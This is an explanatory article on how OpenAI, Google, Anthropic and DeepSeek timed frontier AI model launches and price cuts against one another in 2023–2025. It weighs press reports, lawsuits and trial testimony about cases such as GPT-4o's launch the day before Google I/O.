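# How AI labs timed frontier model launches against one another, 2023–2025

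## What does it mean to time a launch against a rival?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. A small group of American and Chinese companies, or labs, build these models, and between 2023 and 2025 they often launched them within days or hours of one another. Commentators tended to treat the close dates as deliberate attempts to overshadow a rival's conference or respond to its new model. That may be true in a given case, but labs that each launch several models a year will sometimes launch close together by chance.

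On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced a new flagship model in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) that could work across sound, images and text in real time. The next day, Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference, and announced what a post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day*, summed up as "a new version of basically everything AI". Did OpenAI choose its date because Google's conference was about to start?

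A lab times a launch against a rival when it picks a day that it would not have picked had the rival's plans been different. OpenAI had both the notice and a motive to time GPT-4o against Google I/O. Google revealed the date of I/O on 14 March, two months ahead, through an online puzzle that MobileSyrup (2024) reported at the time. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*, described OpenAI as trying to hold on to its lead (the distance between its best released model and a rival's) in a crowded market. But OpenAI would have had the same notice and motive if it had chosen 13 May for its own reasons, such as the model being ready. Only evidence of how OpenAI chose the date can show which happened.

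### The labs

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Its private valuation was $80 billion in May 2024, according to Fortune, and $852 billion two years later, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Google makes the Gemini models and can build them into Search, Gmail, Maps and Android. The same Fortune article treated this reach as Google's main strength, because Gemini could become the most used model without being the best, while OpenAI would have to stay far ahead and keep launching. If so, a day of headlines probably mattered more to OpenAI than to Google in 2024. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells them largely to businesses and software developers.

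Five Chinese labs matter most to the question of timing. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou and publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download a model's parameters and run it. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, many of which also have open weights. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi chatbot and models. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, makes Doubao, and Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, makes Ernie. Two other American rivals, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, launched large models in these years.

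### From a trained model to a public one

A lab can react to a rival only if its own model is close enough to release. The launch is the first day people outside the lab can use the model, and it comes after several stages of work.

To train a model, a lab runs large amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. This usually takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and a lab cannot shorten it to a few days when a competitor announces a launch event. If a lab starts training on the day of a rival's launch, its competing model will not be ready until months later.

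Next, a post-training team refines the raw model to make its answers more useful and less harmful. This can also take months, but the end point is a matter of judgement, so a lab in a hurry can stop early or carry on after the launch. For example, OpenAI launched o1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in a long intermediate text before it answers), on 12 September 2024. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* that, according to one source, the post-training team was still refining o1 nearly three weeks later, although OpenAI normally finished that work before a launch. The company had released a less capable "preview" and a smaller model for mathematics and coding, which still counted as a launch because the public could use both.

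Safety testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities, misuse and failures, requires a fixed amount of preparation, but the testing itself can be shortened or extended. According to a July 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's testers prepared for GPT-4o by booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and holding dry runs a few weeks ahead so they could start as soon as the model arrived. They also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a scorecard of risks, that it would have little time with the results. OpenAI fitted the testing into roughly a week.

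An unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that he and company leaders had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the test results were alarming, OpenAI would release an older version of GPT-4o that had already been tested. The plan to change the model but keep the date shows that the date was firm, though not why.

A bad enough test result is supposed to stop a launch. Under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company may deploy only models that score "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards are in place. A system card is the document in which a lab reports its safety tests and their results. The one for GPT-4o is dated 8 August, almost three months after the launch, which shows that a lab need not delay a release to write up its tests.

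The lab also needs enough server chips to run the model for millions of people, and a company that lacks them may wait months for more. In the meantime, it can ration access. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop* reported that OpenAI opened GPT-4o to paying subscribers first and gave them usage limits up to five times higher than those for free users. A gradual release lets a lab keep its chosen launch date even when it cannot yet serve everyone.

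The last step is the preview, a public showing or access for selected users, which a lab can schedule for almost any day. On 13 May OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice assistant and its text and image features. The text and image features began to reach customers that day. Voice was to follow "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024), but was then delayed until the autumn while OpenAI did more safety tests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted. So 13 May was the launch date for the text and image features but only the announcement date for voice.

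A day is too short to build a frontier model, so a lab that launches one the day after a rival does must already have had it finished or nearly finished. The lab could only choose the launch date in response.

### Five moves

Labs have five main ways of using launch timing or pricing against one another. Each requires different preparation, and different evidence would confirm that a lab had used it.

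| Move | What the lab needs beforehand | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Launching just before a rival's event | A finished model and the date of the event | A record that the lab chose the day with the event in view |
| Launching just after a rival's model | A finished model held in reserve | A record that the rival's launch triggered the release |
| Pulling a launch forward | A model close to completion | An earlier plan that gives a later date |
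| Announcing early without launching | A demonstration, or just a statement | A gap between announcement and launch, and a reason for announcing when it did |
| Cutting a price | Room in the budget | A statement or record that ties the cut to a rival |

Annual conferences are the easiest targets because the host has to publish the date long in advance. A year after GPT-4o launched, the technology site BGR asked *Will ChatGPT Steal Google's Thunder Again Ahead Of I/O 2025?* (2025). Launching just after a rival's model is harder to arrange. Labs rarely give much notice of a new model, so a lab that plans to respond must hold back a release that earns nothing in the meantime.

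A lab can launch on the eve of a rival's conference by pulling the launch forward or by holding a finished model back for a week, and people often overlook the second possibility. Outsiders cannot tell which OpenAI did with GPT-4o without knowing its original plan. Before OpenAI's event, the press expected it to present a search engine, and Android Authority (2024) noted that earlier reports had put this on 9 May. If OpenAI did have an event planned for that day, it moved closer to Google I/O by waiting. If it had meant to launch GPT-4o much later in the year, it pulled the launch forward by months. Similarly, Google released an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro shortly before I/O 2025. BGR remarked that Google had not even waited for its own conference, but this does not establish that Google had ever intended to wait.

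Announcing a product without launching it takes the least work. On the day of the GPT-4o event, Google posted a teaser of an AI system that could respond to camera input and a user's speech. Android Central's *Google showcases a potential answer to GPT-4o ahead of I/O* (2024) pointed out that the product was unreleased. Such an announcement can draw some of the day's attention before the product is ready. It also makes a list of dates harder to interpret if the list mixes announcements with releases.

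A lab can cut prices within hours because it doesn't need a new model to do so. The price here is the list price the lab posts for developers who use the model through its programming interface, usually per million tokens (pieces of text). Labs often cut prices when they launch a model. OpenAI offered GPT-4o to developers at half the price of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the new model only slightly more sophisticated than the old one but much faster and cheaper. Such a cut may be aimed at competitors, or it may equally follow from the model costing less to run, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

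### What counts as evidence

The dates themselves are the weakest evidence that a launch was timed against a rival. Android Central wrote that the timing of OpenAI's event was "not by accident" and gave as its reason that Google's conference began the next day, which is the fact that needs explaining. Close dates are a good reason to look further, and a long run of them might mean more, but a single pair fits coincidence about as well as it fits a deliberate choice.

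Anonymous accounts in the press are better evidence, because they can come from people who were present when the decisions were made. Several people familiar with the GPT-4o launch told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had chosen the date largely because of Google I/O. But readers cannot judge what such sources saw or what grievances they hold, and the sources can be right on one point and wrong on another. On 9 May 2024, Tong, writing for Reuters, cited two people who said that OpenAI would announce a search product the following Monday. OpenAI announced GPT-4o that day instead.

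The number of separate accounts also matters. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about its testing, and The Decoder's article repeated the Washington Post's report. Neither article added a new source, but Kahn and colleagues said they had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with several sources, which adds weight to it.

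A company's own statement ranks higher, since it comes from a named party that can suffer for being wrong, but how much higher depends on what the statement is about. The day after the Reuters story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the Monday event would bring "not gpt-5, not a search engine", as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Anyone could check that claim three days later, and it was true. OpenAI also told Kahn and colleagues that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. Nobody outside the company can check this claim about its motives, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it. A company's statement deserves the most trust when it is inconvenient for the company, as when a lab admits that it moved a date because of a competitor. A denial alone should not outweigh several consistent accounts from insiders, even unnamed ones.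 OpenAI therefore probably chose GPT-4o's launch date deliberately, but this remains unproven.

Internal documents and sworn testimony are the strongest evidence. People write emails and planning notes before they know which version of events will suit them, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Such material is seldom made public, but some was in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial in Oakland. The evidence included emails, text messages and the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to KTVU. The court also heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, who said that Altman had told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said that in one instance Altman had wrongly told her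 that the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board, according to Shopifreaks' *Musk v. Altman trial continues with shocking testimony*.

Sworn testimony can still be disputed. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers spent much of their cross-examination attacking Altman's credibility. When two executives remember a conversation differently, a message from the time is better evidence than either memory. The court dismissed Musk's claims, but the documents and testimony are still useful as evidence about OpenAI.

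A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, has no place on this scale because it sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the date to 13 May after learning of Google's plans. This is the most specific version of the story in circulation, and it is easy to mistake for a finding. The parents' lawyers state at the outset that they plead everything beyond their clients' own acts "upon information and belief". They cite unnamed "reports" for the claim that OpenAI cut months of testing to a week, and one of their quotations from an OpenAI employee matches an anonymous quotation in the Washington Post word for word.

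Repetition makes the allegation look better supported than it is. The Los Angeles Times (2025) attributed the changed deadline to the complaint. A press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs in these cases, instead said the lawsuits "show" that OpenAI compressed its testing to beat Google. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeated much the same charge the following year. None of these sources added a new witness or a planning document. Such evidence can emerge later in a lawsuit, when each side must hand over its records and answer questions under oath. An OpenAI launch schedule from early 2024 would show whether the company had ever planned a later date.

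## How did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic time their launches in 2023 and 2024?

### ChatGPT and the Claude that Anthropic kept back

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a research preview but opening it that day to anyone who made a free account. Roose (2023) reports in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that OpenAI had meant to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots built on it. In mid-November, executives told surprised staff to release a chatbot in about two weeks instead. People with knowledge of the company told Roose that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. The executives also hoped that releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback to improve GPT-4.

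*Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) identified the rival as Anthropic. Rumours had spread inside OpenAI that former colleagues at Anthropic were building a chatbot, and three people who worked at OpenAI at the time said that its leadership then demanded one within weeks. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people. Still, this is one of the better-supported cases of a lab bringing a launch forward, because Roose's sources described the old plan as well as the new one. OpenAI met the deadline by adding a chat window to a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series. GPT-4 itself came out in early 2023 as planned.

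Anthropic did delay the release of Claude, as rumoured. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It published this explanation six days before it announced Claude, when a reputation for restraint was useful to it. As a young company, it may also have had practical reasons to wait, such as a shortage of chips.

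If Hao and Warzel's sources are right, the delay did not have the effect Anthropic wanted. OpenAI reacted to a rumour about a model the public could not use, and the launch that followed probably sped up the competition more than a quiet release of Claude would have.

### Bard and Bing, February 2023

On 6 February 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot called Bard in a blog post. The next day, at its headquarters in Redmond, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a new version of its Bing search engine, which used an OpenAI model to answer questions in conversation.

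When Google announced Bard, it gave access only to a group of "trusted testers" and promised to open it more widely in the coming weeks. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, through a waiting list. Microsoft was only slightly further along. On 7 February, visitors to the new Bing could try some sample questions and join a waiting list for full access.

Google had already scheduled a presentation on search and AI in Paris for 8 February, which is the best reason to think it chose to announce Bard on the 6th because of Microsoft's plans. Otherwise, Paris would have been the natural place to introduce Bard, only two days later. However, Pichai had told investors on 2 February that people would soon be able to use Google's language models, so some announcement was due anyway. Microsoft also did not publicly confirm its event until the 6th, so Google would have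 needed to hear of it earlier. It may have, since journalists had to travel to Redmond. No Google document or named witness has settled whether Microsoft's plans influenced the date.

In an advertisement Google posted for the Bard announcement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger, writing for Reuters, pointed out the mistake on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 8 per cent that day, which took about $100 billion off its market value. Investors may also have been reacting to Bing, or to a Paris event that offered little new. Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal message board, according to a CNBC report by Jennifer Elias. Their complaints are consistent with a hurried date,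 but these employees had not made the decision and were writing after the announcement had gone wrong.

Announcing a product early usually carries little risk, but it went wrong for Google with Bard. People judge a previewed product by a few examples, and Google had left one of its examples for Bard unchecked.

### Three announcements on 14 March 2023

Five weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made announcements on the same Tuesday. They differed in how much an outsider could actually use.

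Of the three companies, only OpenAI immediately offered its model to any member of the public willing to pay. It released GPT-4 to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and put developers on a waiting list. It also showed GPT-4 answering questions about pictures, but limited that feature to a single partner. Anthropic announced Claude and invited businesses to request access, after a closed trial of several months with companies such as Notion and Quora. Google announced an interface for building on PaLM, its large language model, and opened it to a selected few developers. It also described writing tools for Gmail and Google Docs, which it gave to testers.

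Google and Anthropic had some notice of GPT-4's launch. On 9 March, Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said that GPT-4 would arrive the following week, and the German technology site Heise reported it. The five days before the launch were long enough to bring forward an invitation to apply for access. Google also had to consider Microsoft's presentation of AI features for its office software, scheduled for 16 March. Google's writing tools competed more directly with those features than with GPT-4.

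OpenAI had the most freedom to choose its day. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, and the company had spent the months since then testing and refining it. A lab with a model in that state can easily move a launch by a week. But none of the three companies cited a competitor as the reason for the date in its announcement, and no insider account links the launches, as one does for ChatGPT. Anthropic's long trial suggests that Claude was ready for a wider release in any case. The launches around 14 March were close together and there was a plausible motive for timing them against one another, but this evidence doesn't show that the companies did so.

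### Gemini 1.5 and Sora, February 2024

On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that could take in up to a million tokens at a time, enough for several long books. A few hours later, OpenAI drew much of the day's attention by publishing short films made by Sora, a model that generates video from a written description.

Both companies limited access to their models that day rather than launching them to the general public. Google offered Gemini 1.5 Pro to developers and business customers in a limited preview. OpenAI gave Sora to some artists and film-makers and to testers looking for ways to misuse it, and launched it publicly on 9 December, almost ten months later.

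No public evidence shows that either company was reacting to the other when OpenAI previewed Sora and Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February. Sora was so far from launch that OpenAI could show it whenever the films were ready, so it could have responded to Gemini 1.5 the same day, but it could equally have chosen the date a week in advance. OpenAI said it showed Sora to get outside feedback and let the public see what was coming, which explains the preview but not its date. Google's timing was also odd, since it had launched its previous top model, Gemini Ultra, only a week before.

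### GPT-4o and Google I/O, May 2024

The evidence about GPT-4o's launch is much fuller, partly because people who worked on it talked to reporters and partly because it later became an issue in court.

By May 2024 OpenAI had a reason to worry about its lead. Other labs still measured their models against GPT-4, but Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the launch that Anthropic, Cohere and Google had all released models that they said matched or beat it on some tests. Customers and investors could have concluded that OpenAI had fallen behind if Google presented a stronger Gemini at a conference.

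Business Insider's *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI by teasing its new AI* (2024) reported that Google posted a teaser for an AI assistant on X about 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream began. In the clip, a person points a phone camera at a stage and asks what is happening, and the assistant replies that people seem to be setting up for a large event. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI lab, DeepMind, also posted that he was looking forward to I/O the next day.

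Google probably timed the video deliberately. It had known about OpenAI's event for three days, and a gap of half an hour is less likely to be a coincidence than a gap of a day. But companies normally advertise a conference the day before, so Google might have posted the same video that day even if OpenAI had planned nothing. Google did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked for comment outside working hours.

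OpenAI had to spend far more than Google to have a model that customers could start using that day, but it benefited from doing so. *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day* focused mostly on OpenAI because its model was faster, cheaper and available immediately, while readers could not try most of what Google had announced. Still, the post left open which company had won the week.

Journalists quickly treated the date of the GPT-4o demonstration as a tactic. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI's Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA 'Her'*, wrote that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google with the 26-minute demonstration. Goldman (2024), reporting from I/O, used the word "preemptive", which implies that OpenAI would have preferred to wait but moved early to get ahead of a rival. Business Insider cited two X users to support the idea that the date was deliberate. None of this establishes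 how OpenAI chose the date, because a demonstration can take attention from a rival whether or not anyone planned it that way.

#### What insiders said

The best evidence came in October 2024, from people who told Kahn and colleagues that Google's I/O conference had largely determined GPT-4o's launch date. They said OpenAI knew Google would use the conference to introduce many AI features and preview a powerful model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from those announcements and stop people concluding that Google was pulling ahead.

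According to one source, safety staff asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. This makes the account more convincing, because OpenAI could have given them another week if it had been waiting only for the model to be ready. A fixed date makes more sense if something outside the company determined it, and I/O is the obvious candidate. A promise to investors or partners could have had the same effect, though none of the sources mentioned one.

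The reporters interviewed current and former employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements. That reason is believable, but some may also have resented a launch that one source said everyone hated working on. OpenAI denied the account.

#### What the lawsuits add

The claim in the lawsuits is stronger than the insiders' account. If the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* is right that Altman abandoned a plan to launch later in 2024, OpenAI moved the launch forward, perhaps by months. The insiders' account is also consistent with a smaller adjustment, in which OpenAI had a nearly finished model and picked the most useful day in May to launch it.

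Kahn and colleagues support only part of the lawyers' version. Their sources did not mention an earlier schedule or say that Altman personally changed the date. In their account of GPT-4o, Murati was the executive who refused to delay.

The Raine family's lawyers give no source for the earlier schedule, though they cite unnamed reports for the shortened testing. They are also suing ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors for helping to speed up the release, and say they will supply the names once they learn them. If the lawyers had already seen OpenAI's planning documents, they would probably know at least some of those names. They accuse the investors of pressing OpenAI to hurry for "financial and/or competitive objectives", which could include a motive other than Google's conference.

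The family's lawyers later filed the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. It added new material, including a blog post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The wording of the passage about the launch date did not change, and it still had no source.

In November 2025, two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed complaints for other plaintiffs that gave the same account of 13 and 14 May, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported on another wrongful-death suit alleging that OpenAI cut its testing short "to beat Google to market by one day". In June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) opened with a more general motive, alleging that Altman feared OpenAI was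 falling behind its competitors.

The most detailed version is in Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. The lawyers allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o after completing rigorous safety testing, but that Altman "scrapped that plan" to draw attention away from Google. The story has become more specific since 2025, but the lawyers still cite nothing to support it. Tech Justice Law is also involved in most of these cases and was among the Raine family's original lawyers. Complaints that share lawyers and wording should count as one account of the launch, however many plaintiffs there are.

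#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has said little publicly about GPT-4o's launch date since the lawsuits began. When the Raine family sued in August 2025, the company told the Los Angeles Times that it sympathised with them and was reviewing the filing. It answered in court on 25 November and published a statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which said the family had quoted parts of their son's conversations that needed more context. The statement does not address when or why OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

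The court filing was mainly about what caused the death. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused it and had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. That answers the charge of poor testing, but it would not show that the launch date had nothing to do with Google, because a lab can test a model properly and still choose its launch date in response to a competitor.

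Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reported that OpenAI and Altman entered a general denial. In California, this contests all the important allegations in a complaint at once, including here the one about the date, without answering them one by one. Such denials are routine. The plaintiffs must still prove that Altman moved the launch, but the denial contains no other account of how OpenAI settled on 13 May.

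#### What came out of Musk v. Altman

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 was the best chance so far for better evidence to emerge, since executives testified under oath about how Altman ran the company. Khaleej Times reported that Murati said he had been deceptive with her at times. Her testimony is relevant to how far to trust Altman's own explanations, but it does not show when he chose the launch date for GPT-4o.

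According to Tech Justice Law's summary in the Lines complaint, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the board had not known about the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. She also said that Altman had decided to launch a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a review by the company's deployment safety board. Both statements concern who approved the launches, not whether OpenAI timed them around rivals' releases.

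The Lines complaint came after the testimony, and the plaintiffs had every incentive to use whatever helped them. It cites press reports of the trial several times in the paragraphs just before the one on the launch date, but it cites none for the claim that Altman abandoned a later schedule. If a witness had described that decision in open court, the complaint would almost certainly have quoted it.

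The trial may not have covered the subject. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was not a trial about the safety risks of AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury's verdict for Altman and OpenAI, which KTVU reported, is therefore not evidence either way about GPT-4o. A relevant message could still be among the exhibits or in records that the court never saw.

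Google published the date of its I/O conference on 14 March. OpenAI's leaders agreed on a fallback plan for GPT-4o in April, according to the investigation that the Sun Journal republished, so they must already have expected to launch fairly soon. If Altman changed an existing plan because of the conference, he probably did it between the March announcement and the April agreement, unless he had private information about Google's plans earlier.

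OpenAI probably chose 13 May to get ahead of Google. Several insiders said so, and Murati's refusal to move the date fits their account. The further claim, that Altman threw out a schedule with a much later date, has no public support beyond the complaints themselves. It may be true, but the first claim does not prove it.

### o1 and the investors, September 2024

OpenAI's next major launch, o1, suggests that not every hurried release was a response to a rival's event. Altman pushed to release the model almost immediately after OpenAI trained it, according to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues. Many of the teams under Murati thought it was not ready, but the company overruled them.

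The source attributed the timing to fundraising. OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and Altman wanted to show investors that its models were still ahead of everyone else's. Competition mattered because investors were comparing OpenAI with other labs, but no particular launch by a competitor set the date. When asked about this, OpenAI provided a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who said that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations but did not address the fundraising.

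This account comes from one person, so it is weaker than the evidence for GPT-4o. But it shows how a lab can rush a launch without aiming it at a competitor. If Google had held a conference on 13 September, o1's launch would have looked aimed at Google, like GPT-4o's.

### December 2024

OpenAI ended 2024 with "12 Days of OpenAI", a series with one announcement each weekday from 5 to 20 December. Altman revealed the series only the day before it began. Google released several models during the same weeks.

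| Date | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December | The full version of o1, for paying subscribers | |
| 9 December | Sora, for paying subscribers in many countries | |
| 11 December | ChatGPT inside Apple's software | Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental version for developers and users of the Gemini app |
| 12 December | Live video in ChatGPT's voice mode, for paying subscribers | |
| 16 December | ChatGPT's web search, for all registered users | Veo 2, a video model, through a waiting list |
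| 19 December | More desktop programs that ChatGPT could work with | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental reasoning model that developers could try |
| 20 December | A preview of o3, for safety researchers who applied | |

Some of these launches look timed to respond to a rival's. Google showed Veo 2 a week after OpenAI launched Sora, and OpenAI presented o3, its new reasoning model, a day after Google released one. But OpenAI made an announcement every working day for more than two weeks, so anything Google released on a weekday in that period would have coincided with one.

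Google's plans also seem to have come first. In late October, well before Altman announced the twelve days, Alex Heath reported in The Verge that Google was aiming to release its next major Gemini model in December. Google therefore probably didn't produce Gemini 2.0 as an answer to OpenAI's series, though it could still have adjusted the exact day. OpenAI had more than a month's warning of a big Google release when it planned the series. No insider has said publicly that this was why OpenAI chose December, and the company might have wanted to clear its backlog before the holidays anyway.

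OpenAI had not published the order of its twelve days of announcements, so it could swap one day's product for another's without the public noticing. It may have done so with its live video feature, which it first demonstrated on 13 May and began to offer on 12 December. The day before that release, Google had again demonstrated its own camera assistant, which was still available only to testers. The one-day gap is only suggestive without an internal schedule showing whether OpenAI changed its plan that week.

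OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 with striking test results, which let it claim the lead before the end of the year, but it did not launch o3 until 16 April 2025. OpenAI never sold the version it had previewed. ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of the tests OpenAI had highlighted, said in April that OpenAI had confirmed the public model was different from the one ARC Prize tested in December.

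## What did American labs bring forward or make cheaper after DeepSeek-R1?

On 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI previewed o3, DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Epoch AI agreed in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that the two were level on benchmarks. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model, and invited developers to train their own models on R1's answers.

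R1's price drew as much attention as its performance. DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's prices for o1 were $15 and $60 (VentureBeat, *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*), about 27 times as high.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained V3 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score. After further training on reasoning and ordinary writing, a last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful. A lab that already had a strong general model could add these stages fairly quickly. In *On DeepSeek and Export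 Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that turning V3 into R1 had cost very little.

### Why the reaction took a week

American technology shares fell sharply only on Monday 27 January, a week after R1's weights, prices and test results became public. That day Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its value, or about $600 billion, and the Nasdaq fell 3 per cent.

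DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store over the weekend, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* attributed the sell-off to the app's sudden popularity and DeepSeek's claim of low development costs, which made investors question the billions that Western companies were spending on data centres. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and that people should have noticed it in December. He suspected that R1 became famous largely because it showed users its reasoning, while o1 showed them only the final answer.

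The delay makes it harder to say what counts as a response. A lab that followed DeepSeek closely could have reacted on 20 January, or even in December, when Amodei says Anthropic took notice of V3. A company worried mainly about investors had little reason to act before the 27th. The safest test is whether a plan was on record before R1 came out.

### o3-mini and the promise to "pull up some releases"

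Altman responded to the excitement that Monday in a post that BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* printed in full. He called R1 impressive for its price, promised much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases."

Altman's remark is some evidence that DeepSeek-R1 led OpenAI to bring releases forward, but he also had another reason to promise faster launches. News outlets reported that week that OpenAI was discussing an investment of tens of billions of dollars with SoftBank, and the promise might have reassured SoftBank after the fall in Nvidia's share price. Altman did not say which releases he meant or when OpenAI had originally planned them.

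Four days later, on 31 January, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model. OpenAI had planned that timing before R1 came out, although the headline of Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) linked the launch to DeepSeek. On 20 December, Altman said that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January, Quartz reported. On 17 January, three days before R1 and exactly two weeks before the launch, he said that OpenAI had finalised a version and would launch it in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). R1 may have discouraged OpenAI from delaying o3-mini, but OpenAI did not bring the launch forward.

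DeepSeek may have had more influence on the terms of access, which Altman announced only after R1 came out. He promised o3-mini to free ChatGPT users on 23 January, and on 26 January he said ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get 100 queries a day, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. At launch, Plus subscribers got 150 a day (OpenAI, 2025).

The usage limit rose by half in five days, and the market fell midway through that period. A limit is easy to change at the last minute, and raising it would be a natural response to a free competitor. But OpenAI didn't give that reason, and it might simply have found that it had enough chips. OpenAI promised free access before DeepSeek's app topped the charts. If that promise was a response to DeepSeek, OpenAI was reacting to the model rather than the panic.

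### Deep research and Gemini 2.0

On Sunday 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report that cites its sources. It ran on a version of o3, and at first only subscribers who paid $200 a month could use it. OpenAI had not announced an earlier date for it, so it is the best candidate for a release that Altman "pulled up".

There is still little evidence that R1 led OpenAI to release deep research earlier. The Sunday launch is weak evidence of hurry, because OpenAI presented the tool from Tokyo, where it was already Monday morning and where Altman was appearing with SoftBank. Google had launched a research tool with the same name in December, so OpenAI also had an earlier competitor to respond to. At most, R1 could have sped up the last stage of the work.

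Google planned its next launch before R1 came out, and it missed its own target by several days. When it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December, it said that general availability and more model sizes would follow in January. It made Flash generally available on 5 February, along with test versions of a larger model, Pro, and a cheaper one, Flash-Lite. Google may still have hurried to finish a project that was running behind.

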